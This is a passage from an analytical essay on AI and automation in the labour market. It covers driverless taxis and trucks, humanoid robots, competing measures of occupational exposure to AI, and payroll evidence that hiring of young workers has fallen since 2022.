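The estimate left out any new jobs and came with a warning that the changes might take years or decades. It was not a forecast for 2026, although people often quoted it as if driverless vehicles were about to arrive. Heavy truck drivers make up more than half of the total, so the estimate depends mainly on trucks.

Automation reached taxis first. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, was running driverless cars in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to state figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If a full-time driver completes two rides an hour, or 80 in a 40-hour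 week, those rides equal the work of about 4,500 drivers. Not all of that work was taken from drivers, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home.

Waymo's fleet is still small but growing quickly. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, and the company reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even if each car did the work of three full-time drivers, 20,000 cars would replace 60,000 people. That is less than 3% of the lower estimate from 2016, though it could be a large share of the drivers in a few cities. Costs could slow the expansion, because Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger and the company employs people to assist them remotely.

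Official figures would be slow to show harm to drivers. The employer surveys leave out the self-employed, including most people who drive for Uber and Lyft, so these drivers might lose much of their income without the surveys recording a lost job. The survey categories have also changed, so the 41,050 taxi drivers counted in 2025 are not comparable with the 180,960 taxi drivers and chauffeurs counted in 2015.

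Trucks are much further behind. Kodiak, one of the main developers, had still not started driverless long-haul service in September 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company's safety case, the documented argument that the truck is safe enough to run without a driver, was 93% complete and that the company planned to launch by the end of the year. Its competitor Aurora already carries commercial freight without drivers. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June. One long-haul driver, at around 100,000 miles a year, would take about four and a half years to cover that distance.

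Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 driverless trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the new hardware is cheaper and designed to last a million miles. But Aurora expected to have only 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of the year (中财网, *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*, 2026, in Chinese), while the United States has more than two million heavy truck drivers.

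According to the same report, Aurora wants customers to buy their own trucks from 2027 and pay at least 85 cents a mile for the driving system. A driver who earns the median wage of $28.19 an hour and averages 40 miles an hour costs about 70 cents a mile in wages, and benefits and payroll taxes bring that close to Aurora's fee. The larger gain comes from running the truck for more hours, because federal rules let a driver drive for only 11 hours before a long rest. Long motorway routes are therefore the most profitable to automate, and short local deliveries with a lot of loading are the least.

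Regulation has also mattered. California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks only in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak. Days earlier, the Teamsters, which represents many truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). Texas has been more welcoming, and Volvo and its partners launched an autonomous service there in the autumn (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026).

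Driving only partly fits the claim that low-wage work is automated first. Taxi and delivery drivers were low-paid in 2015, but heavy truck drivers earned more than the median worker then and still do. If driverless technology succeeds most in trucking, the largest group of workers it displaces will be middle earners. Many of them have no degree and would find it hard to earn as much in other work.

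### Why work in varied settings has held out

In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at draughts and intelligence tests, but that engineers found it extremely hard to give a machine the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been evolving to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is more recent, and people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it.

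Machine learning systems learn from examples instead of written rules. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text already online, but there was no comparable record of what hands feel when they fold a sheet or turn a stiff key. A robot has to collect much of that experience by moving real objects, which is slow and causes breakages, or in simulations that get friction and soft materials slightly wrong.

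In 2016, the Executive Office of the President anticipated part of this when it compared drivers with housecleaners, two jobs that require little formal education, and expected automation to affect drivers sooner. A self-driving car has a definite goal, to reach an address while obeying a set of rules, whereas a robot told to "clean the house" has to work out what counts as clean and what belongs where. Driving was probably also easier to automate because roads have standard signs and markings, and because a car mainly has to avoid touching things rather than handle them.

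Reliability adds to the problem because physical jobs consist of many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a failure at any step spoils the job, the chance of finishing n steps is

pⁿ

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. People also make mistakes, such as dropping things, but they usually notice and correct them, so the ability to recover may matter more than a higher success rate at each step.

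Frey and Osborne counted perception and manipulation among their bottlenecks, so in a sense they agreed with Moravec. But they wrongly expected creative and social intelligence to be the last abilities automated. Broady and colleagues describe how much progress software has since made on both. In one 2025 experiment, language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. Passing such a test is much easier than calming an angry customer, but few people in 2013 would have expected software to pass one before a robot could clean a hotel room.

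### Humanoid robots: demonstrations and paid work

Robots have also improved a great deal, though video evidence is the easiest to misread. Broady and colleagues mention a four-legged robot that plays badminton and a version of Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas that uses a single AI model to walk, grasp and pick up what it has dropped. These demonstrations show that a machine can do a task at least some of the time, in a place its engineers chose. They don't show what the machine costs or how often it fails over a full shift.

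The documented results from paid work are more modest. By November 2025, Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, which pays a fee for the service instead of buying the robot. That month, the company Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW factory in South Carolina, in about 1,250 hours of running time. Each cycle had to take no more than 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, and Figure aimed to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift. The forearm failed more often than any other component.

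Both jobs involve moving one kind of object between fixed points, much like fitting windscreens on an assembly line. Neither robot was working in the varied settings that protect cleaners and carers from automation. Homes are harder for robots, and when 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, it said an employee could steer the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

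At that price, the cost of the hardware is no longer the main obstacle. Ignoring repairs and electricity, the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour is

(k + s × h) / v

where k is the hourly cost of the robot, s the share of the time a human operator has to help, h the operator's hourly pay and v the robot's speed relative to a person's. Suppose a $20,000 robot runs for 6,000 hours over three years, so that k is $3.33. If it needed no help and worked as fast as a person, it would be far cheaper than a hand packer on $17.44 an hour. If it works at half speed and an operator on $20 an hour has to help for a quarter of the time, the cost is $16.67, and almost all of the saving has gone.

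Frey and Osborne's example, the $22,000 robot Baxter, fits this calculation. Its manufacturer, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018 after weak sales. Baxter was cheap enough, but it was too slow and imprecise for many of the jobs factories wanted done. Newer robots learn much faster, so low-paid manual workers could quickly lose their protection from automation if speed and reliability improve together, though a cheaper robot that still needs frequent help would change much less.

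## Why exposure measures since 2018 point to better-paid work

Language models can read, write, calculate and answer questions without having to grasp or carry anything, so they avoid the physical problems that keep robots out of kitchens and hotel rooms. People who do this kind of work for a living earn more, on average, than people who clean, pack or cook. Most researchers who have scored occupations for exposure to modern AI have therefore found the highest exposure in better-paid work, the reverse of Frey and Osborne's result.

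*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares six sets of scores with each occupation's median US salary in 2022. The table lists the sets from oldest to newest.

| What the scores come from | As salary rises, scores | Two highest-ranked occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's expert labels and bottleneck ratings | fall steeply | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters |
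| Ratings of suitability for machine learning | do not change | Mechanical drafters, morticians |
| Wording that AI patents share with job tasks | rise | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians |
| Ratings of the abilities each job needs | rise most | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners |
| GPT-4's ratings of tasks | rise | Telephone operators, telemarketers |
| Records of how people use Claude and ChatGPT | rise | Data warehousing specialists, business intelligence analysts |

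The reversal is largely due to language models' ability to write and persuade. Frey and Osborne had expected these skills to protect well-paid jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) asked online workers to judge work activities against 23 criteria, and the resulting ratings show no relation to salary. The criteria counted high stakes against automation, which probably lowered the scores of some well-paid jobs. All the occupations scored between 2.83 and 3.91 on a five-point scale, so slight differences in judgement could reorder them.

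### Patents and abilities

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compared the wording of patents with that of job descriptions. A patent for a system that diagnoses disease, for example, would yield the pair "diagnose, disease", which closely matches one of a doctor's tasks. The more of these matches an occupation has, the higher its exposure.

Webb did this for three technologies and found that low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. Frey and Osborne could therefore be right about robots even if they were wrong about AI. However, patents record what inventors thought worth protecting. Steele and Cruz suggest that inventors patent equipment more readily than new uses of a general language model, which may be why wastewater treatment operators came first.

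Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, started from the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe jobs, such as oral expression and arm steadiness. Online respondents had rated how closely each ability relates to ten uses of AI, including translation and image recognition. An occupation's exposure is

Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

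where A is how closely AI relates to an ability, L is how much the occupation relies on that ability, I is how important the ability is there, and the sums cover all 52 abilities. For the 2023 version, Felten and his co-authors kept only the ratings for language modelling. Telemarketers came first, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages, history and law, and exposure rose strongly with pay across 708 occupations.

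Dropping nine of the ten uses of AI barely changed the ranking. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.979, although one would not expect image recognition and chatbots to affect the same jobs equally. The measure may therefore mostly capture how much a job depends on mental rather than physical abilities. It also does not distinguish between replacing workers and assisting them. As Felten and colleagues point out, a language model could give a telemarketer useful prompts during a call or make the call itself.

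### Scoring an occupation task by task

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had human raters and, separately, GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

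Take a hypothetical occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks. A language model could speed up 6 of them directly and 8 more with added software, which leaves 6 that it could not. Exposure is then

(6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20 = 0.5

If all the tasks take equally long and the model halves the time for each exposed one, workers save 15% of their time at first and 35% once somebody has built the software, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half the work would disappear. An occupation with 10 directly exposed tasks and 10 unexposed ones would also score 0.5, as would one where all 20 tasks need software that does not exist yet.

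By this measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. O*NET sorts occupations into five zones by how much preparation they require. In the lowest zone, where median pay was $30,230, no workers were in occupations that scored above 0.5. The share rose to 6%, 11% and 35% in the next three zones, then fell to 26% in the highest, where median pay was $80,980. Eloundou and colleagues also found many exceptions, including low-paid occupations with high exposure.

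The exact scores are much less certain than they look. Human raters and GPT-4 gave the same label to only about two thirds of tasks, and many of the human raters worked on AI rather than in the occupations they were judging. When Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico repeated the exercise in 2026 with three newer models, average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models. The ratings published in 2023 also describe what language models could do that year, so they probably understate what current models can do.

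### What people use AI for

Usage records provide a check on these ratings. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude, and in 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined them with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to create a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory halve the time it takes and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It then scores

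0.5 + 0.5 × a

where a is the share of that use in which Claude does the task rather than helping a person do it. A task that people always hand over completely scores 1, and one for which they only want help scores 0.5.

Computer programmers were the most exposed, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were also near the top, at 67%. About 30% of workers had no exposure, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

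Morgan Stanley's economists found an even larger gap in 2026. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they put median pay at $97,000 in high-exposure occupations and $46,000 in low-exposure ones. Nearly 70% of workers in the high-exposure group had a bachelor's degree, compared with about 10% in the other. Both comparisons cover only the most and least exposed workers, so they do not show whether exposure rises steadily with pay in between.

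Data from a single company's product also reflect who uses it. Programmers rank first for exposure partly because they use Claude so much. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 American conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot, which people use much less for programming. They recorded both what the user was trying to do and what the chatbot did. For example, someone who asks how to print a document is trying to operate office equipment, while the chatbot is doing a trainer's job.

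An occupation's score depends on how many of its activities are common in the conversations, how often Copilot completes them and how much of each activity it can cover. Interpreters and translators scored highest, at 0.49. About 98% of their work overlapped with common uses of Copilot, which completed 88% of the requests and could handle at least a moderate part of the activity in 57% of cases. Their score is the product of these three figures.

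The Copilot scores have almost no relation to pay. When occupations are weighted by employment, the correlation is 0.07, so differences in pay account for about 0.5% of the variation in scores. Water treatment operators, who are near the top of the patent ranking, score zero on the Copilot measure. The usage data are therefore clearer evidence of high exposure in office work than in well-paid work.

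### Higher exposure below the very top

In several measures, exposure peaks below the highest-paid jobs. In the task ratings, jobs in the zone requiring the most preparation were slightly less exposed than those in the zone below. When Tomlinson and colleagues left out the best-paid tenth of workers, the correlation with pay rose to 0.13. Steele and Cruz averaged five measures and found that the highest-paid jobs, mostly doctors and chief executives, were near the middle for exposure. Doctors examine patients in person, and much of an executive's work is dealing with people and taking responsibility for decisions.

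Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, found a similar peak when they looked at what AI could learn to do next. In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, and the training process rewards attempts that succeed. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used a language model to judge how suitable each of 17,951 tasks was for this kind of training. Tasks that need a body received zero, and this applied to 44% of those scored. The others received marks from 1 to 10 on eight properties, such as whether the result is easy to check and whether developers can simulate the workplace cheaply. If S is the average mark, the task's score is

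(S − 1) / 9 × 100

The average score was 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs, rose to 42.7 in the eighth tenth and fell to 39.0 in the highest. After adjustment for seniority, an occupation's average salary had no clear relation to its score. The pay data came from public professional profiles with an average salary of $93,783, so the lowest tenth probably includes too few cleaners and kitchen workers, and the real difference between the bottom and the top could be larger.

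The correlation between these scores and the task ratings is 0.91 across all tasks, but only 0.38 when physical tasks are excluded. Much of the agreement between the two measures is therefore that software cannot do physical work. The division between physical and other work may also explain much of the relation between exposure and pay. The order within office work is far less certain.

The two measures also differ on some occupations that involve monitoring equipment. Power plant operators and railway conductors write little, so they score low on the task ratings, but they score high for reinforcement learning because the results of their work are easy to check. Workers in this group earn $75,798 on average, well below the average for the sample. If reinforcement learning drives the next advances in AI, exposure could spread to jobs that pay less than the ones most exposed now.

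### Clerks and call-centre staff

A supporter of the low-wage-first case could use the Copilot results to argue that counting occupations is misleading. Historians and customer service representatives have similar scores (0.48 and 0.44), but the United States has about 3,000 historians and 2.9 million customer service representatives, who are paid less. A ranking that counts each occupation once gives the two groups equal weight. Sorting occupations into broad groups shows how many modestly paid workers have high scores.

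| Occupation group | Copilot score | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.32 | 13.3 million |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.30 | 5.2 million |
| Office and administrative support | 0.29 | 18.2 million |
| Business and finance | 0.24 | 10.1 million |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.18 | 13.1 million |
| Management | 0.14 | 10.4 million |
| Law | 0.13 | 1.2 million |
| Construction | 0.08 | 6.2 million |
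| Healthcare support | 0.05 | 7.1 million |

Sales and office workers number over 31 million, six times as many as computing and mathematics workers, and score about as high. Food service workers score above managers and lawyers, though this is probably misleading. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overstate how useful a chatbot is in jobs such as passenger attendant, where giving information is only part of the work. The same is likely true of restaurant hosts.

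The argument is stronger when using AI to automate work is separated from using it to assist workers. Bank tellers and payroll clerks handle many transactions that follow fixed rules and leave a record that software can check. Data entry keyers, payroll clerks, order clerks and insurance claims clerks all score above 70 for reinforcement learning, compared with an average of 29 across occupations. Anthropic also reports that customer service tasks increasingly appear in requests from businesses that build Claude into their own software. According to Steele and Cruz, about 70% of requests from such software hand over the whole task, compared with 40% in the Claude app. They also found that, among occupations that use Claude heavily, those that use it more for assistance pay modestly more.

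This is good evidence that AI could replace many modestly paid workers while assisting better-paid ones, but it does not suggest that the lowest-paid workers would be replaced first. Clerks and customer service representatives typically earn much more than cashiers, and some of the lowest exposure scores belong to low-paid cleaners, dishwashers and nursing assistants. The pattern is closer to that of the computer era, when clerical work in the middle of the pay range declined, than to the forecasts of the 2010s.

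### Exposure in poorer countries

Many international comparisons give an occupation the same exposure score in every country. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) instead used a language model to classify 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 countries. It counted a task as exposed if any existing technology, including ordinary software and robots, could realistically take over a meaningful part of the work in that country. The exposed share ranged from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

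| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed by US standards but not under local conditions | 43% | 7% |
| Exposed tasks suited mainly to rule-based software | over 50% | about 25% |
| Exposed tasks suited mainly to robots and other machinery | about 5% | about 25% |
| Exposed tasks in which AI plays an important part | about 35% | over 70% |

Automation requires equipment, digital records and connected systems, which many employers in poor countries do not have. A clerk who works from paper files is harder to replace with software than one whose files are in a database. Even so, Garg and colleagues found that clerical work was exposed even in low-income countries, while professional, business and computing work became more exposed as national income rose. In most low-income countries, the exposed tasks were mainly ones where technology would replace workers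 rather than assist them.

Workers in poorer countries therefore have less exposure overall, but a larger share of it carries a risk of displacement. The classifications depend on a language model's knowledge of local conditions, which is probably weakest for the poorest countries. However, adding them to a standard forecast improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries with European data, which gives them some outside support. A low-income country that relied on the American scores would greatly overestimate automation, but it would be right to pay attention to the risk to clerks.

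### Frey and Osborne's reappraisal

Frey and Osborne largely stood by their forecast in *Generative AI and the future of work* (2024), written in 2023. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where Frey works, they expected the bottlenecks they identified in 2013 to keep limiting automation unless there were major breakthroughs. Because generative AI made many mistakes, they thought employers would confine it for the time being to lower-stakes work, such as customer service. This fits the clerical pattern better than the idea that highly paid professionals go first.

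On creativity, they argued that AI does best when developers know what to optimise, such as the score in a video game. Nobody can specify this for something entirely new, so Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". This argument is reasonable for novels but weaker for work whose results software can check. A new program can be tested, for example, so developers can reward a system for passing the tests without knowing in advance what a good solution looks like. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that a system trained this way can outperform the best human workers.

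The evidence for the social bottleneck is mixed. Steele and Cruz found that people often used Claude for teaching and advising, which seemed to depend on social skills. But most of this use helped a person do the work, and people rarely used Claude or ChatGPT to care for others, negotiate or manage staff.

### Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, who runs the company that makes Claude, gave a much more alarming forecast in May 2025, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. This was a judgement rather than a published calculation. Amodei sees new models before the public does, but his company benefits when investors believe its products are powerful.

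Exposure scores can't show whether Amodei is right, because they usually give everyone in an occupation the same score. A junior lawyer who summarises documents would score the same as a partner who advises clients. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink grouped jobs by seniority, entry-level jobs averaged 37.0, mid-level jobs 42.9 and executives 34.2. These averages show only which occupations employ many junior people, so they don't refute Amodei, even though mid-level jobs scored highest.

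Productivity experiments do not settle the question either. Steele and Cruz describe a trial with 453 professionals in which ChatGPT helped the less skilled writers most. They also describe a study of about 5,000 call-centre workers, who resolved 14% more problems an hour with AI-generated suggestions, and the less skilled workers again gained most. An employer might hire more beginners because they become useful sooner, or fewer because each one gets more done. US unemployment was 4.1% when Lichtenberg wrote in September 2026, but Amodei's forecast runs until 2030.

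### What an exposure score leaves out

Two occupations with the same exposure can need very different numbers of workers after AI arrives. Steele and Cruz illustrate this with a firm that produces reports using software and analysts:

Y = (0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the number of reports, A is the effective amount of software and H is the analysts' hours. The higher ρ is, the more easily software can replace analysts. The firm starts with 10 units of software and 10 hours of analysts' time, and produces 10 reports. An AI upgrade then doubles the effective amount of software.

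| | Software mainly assists analysts (ρ = −1) | Software easily replaces analysts (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the same 10 hours | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Hours needed for the original 10 reports | 6.7 | 1.8 |

If customers want only 10 reports, analysts lose a third of their hours in one case and over 80% in the other. If cheaper reports attract enough new customers, analysts may lose no hours. An exposure score doesn't measure this demand.

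Exposure measures also leave out the cost of automation. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that building a training environment is a fixed cost, so the trade-off described earlier between pay and the number of workers also applies to clerks.

Legal rules can keep people in charge of work that software could do. In the task ratings, authorising drug refills is fully exposed, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for it. A language model may be able to prepare the authorisation, but a pharmacy generally needs approval from a licensed prescriber.

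Adoption is also hard to predict. Lichtenberg describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers by researchers connected with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in which exposure scores explained only about half of the variation in AI use. The scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did, because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. Special education teachers and laundry workers used AI about twice as much as predicted.

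Exposure measures seem somewhat more informative about jobs when they include data on actual AI use. Anthropic compared its measure with official US employment projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. The task ratings alone were not related to projected growth. Even with the usage data, the link is weak, and it is to another forecast rather than to jobs employers have cut.

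## Employment and pay since 2022: who has lost ground

Payroll records are a more direct test for displacement than exposure scores, because they count people in jobs. The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that employ over 26 million people. It follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by their exposure to language models and divides them into fifths.

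The study found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which suggests a mild slowdown at most. Employment fell by about 2% among workers aged 22 to 25 but grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

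### The gap among young workers

The fall for 22- to 25-year-olds came entirely from the more exposed occupations.

| Occupations | Share of the age group's jobs, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Effect on the age group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% | +4 points |

Suppose each set of occupations had started with 100 young workers. The exposed set would have ended with 89 and the other with 110, so the shortfall is

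1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

or 19%. This does not mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Their numbers fell by 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth elsewhere. Measured in the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

Firms created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and departures fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in others. If firms had been dismissing young workers to replace them with AI, departures should have risen.

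The way people use AI also seems to matter. Using records of conversations with Claude, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors separated automation use from complementary use. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations with one standard deviation more automation use. The link weakened steadily with age. Complementary use had no clear link to young people's employment, but went with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people used Claude most. These comparisons make AI a more plausible cause, although states and occupations that use a lot of AI differ from others in many ways.

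### Why beginners might be affected first

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Accounting rules and the syntax of a programming language are codified, while knowing which client's figures need a second look is tacit. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, and language models learned from text that contains a lot of it. An experienced accountant with an AI system may get more done, while the firm has less reason to hire someone to prepare the first draft.

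To test this, they scored occupations on codified knowledge, based mainly on the education a job requires, and on tacit knowledge, based on the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Entry-level employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, and employment of experienced workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. Only the second result remained statistically significant after they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, by Davis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, makes the same distinction and finds signs of both replacement and assistance in employment and wage data.

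A simpler explanation is that any employer who wants fewer staff can stop hiring before dismissing anyone, and young people depend most on hiring. Many people enter exposed occupations at 22 or later, after finishing a degree, so a general hiring freeze would reduce the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs especially quickly. However, the payroll data show a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

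### Earlier trends, education and national surveys

The three economists do not attribute the gap to AI, partly because exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work suffered less in the pandemic. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and a return to normal could explain them. It could not explain the other 17, which took the most exposed occupations below their 2018–2019 level.

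Education is harder to account for. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms it shrank from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' skills, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

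The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The table gives the percentage-point difference in young people's employment growth from 2022 to 2024 between the most and least exposed fifths.

| Industries | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
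| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey account for some of the disagreement. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and young people they did not hire may have found similar work at smaller ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that their estimates of changes within firms became more sensitive to the choice of method after they improved the data. The close agreement in professional, information and financial services is good evidence that young people lost ground there, but the 19% figure probably overstates the national gap.

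### Remote work and interest rates

Economists agree more about the fall in junior hiring than about its cause. According to Fortune (2026), the share of new hires going to junior workers is roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains more of this decline than AI does. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and reduces how much they learn from colleagues, so hiring them becomes a worse investment.

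Remote work and AI are difficult to separate because they affect many of the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two kinds of exposure. Software developers are near the top for both, and janitors near the bottom. If researchers look only at AI exposure, and the ordinary correlation is also about 0.77, the effect they find will be

a + 0.77 × w

where a is the true effect of AI exposure and w the true effect of remote work, both for an equally large difference between occupations. If AI has no effect and remote work lowers the junior share of hires by 5 points, the study will still seem to show that AI lowered it by about 3.9 points.

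Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025. Considered separately, AI and remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 points in the junior share of hires between an occupation with little remote work, such as carpentry, and one with a lot, such as financial analysis. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same analysis, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions with advertisements for remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors over the next three years than comparable firms and regions did.

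The payroll data show a different result. Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 18 points to 15. Exposed young workers also fell behind in occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler classified hires by the seniority of the job, using online profiles, while the payroll study used workers' ages. A 23-year-old hired into a mid-level job would count as young in the payroll study but not as junior in Lambert and Schindler's.

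The timing supports Lambert and Schindler's explanation for the early part of the decline. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that the junior share began falling in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. He also suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate, routine pieces that software could then take over, in which case the two explanations partly overlap.

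Interest rates are another possible cause, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. However, the payroll gap barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), notes that in an earlier version of the payroll study with extra controls, the decline became notable only in 2024. By then AI was more capable and more firms were using it. Remote work, interest rates and pandemic over-hiring therefore probably explain much of the fall in 2022 and 2023, and AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline.

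### What happened at firms that use AI

If AI is reducing junior employment, we might expect the largest falls at firms that use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark by linking survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of jobs, pay and hours. The study covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks and customer support staff.

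In Denmark, two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had done no better or worse in earnings or hours than similar workers who did not. The estimates rule out average effects of more than 2% on either. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined there too, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline.

The work itself had changed more than employment or pay. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the technology had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced, compared with 8% at other workplaces. These new tasks are a small example of reinstatement. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The records stop in December 2024, before the American gap widened further.

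American firms that spend heavily on AI have been growing. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combined payment records with workforce data for 21,559 firms. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Over the next two years, the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had 10.2% higher headcount than similar firms that had not yet adopted, and 12% higher entry-level headcount. Headcount did not change significantly at adopters that spent less.

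Firms that adopted AI were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, which is why Kharazian and colleagues compared them with later adopters. But a firm that expects to expand may buy AI and hire at the same time, without one causing the other. The gains were concentrated in the information sector. All three economists work for companies with an interest in the subject, either Ramp, which sells software for managing business spending, or Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data.

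Total employment can fall even when firms that adopt AI grow. Suppose two rival firms each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110, while its rival shrinks to 85. A study comparing them would find that the adopter did much better, although together they lost five jobs. Such comparisons can also miss displacement if firms without AI stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt it soon.

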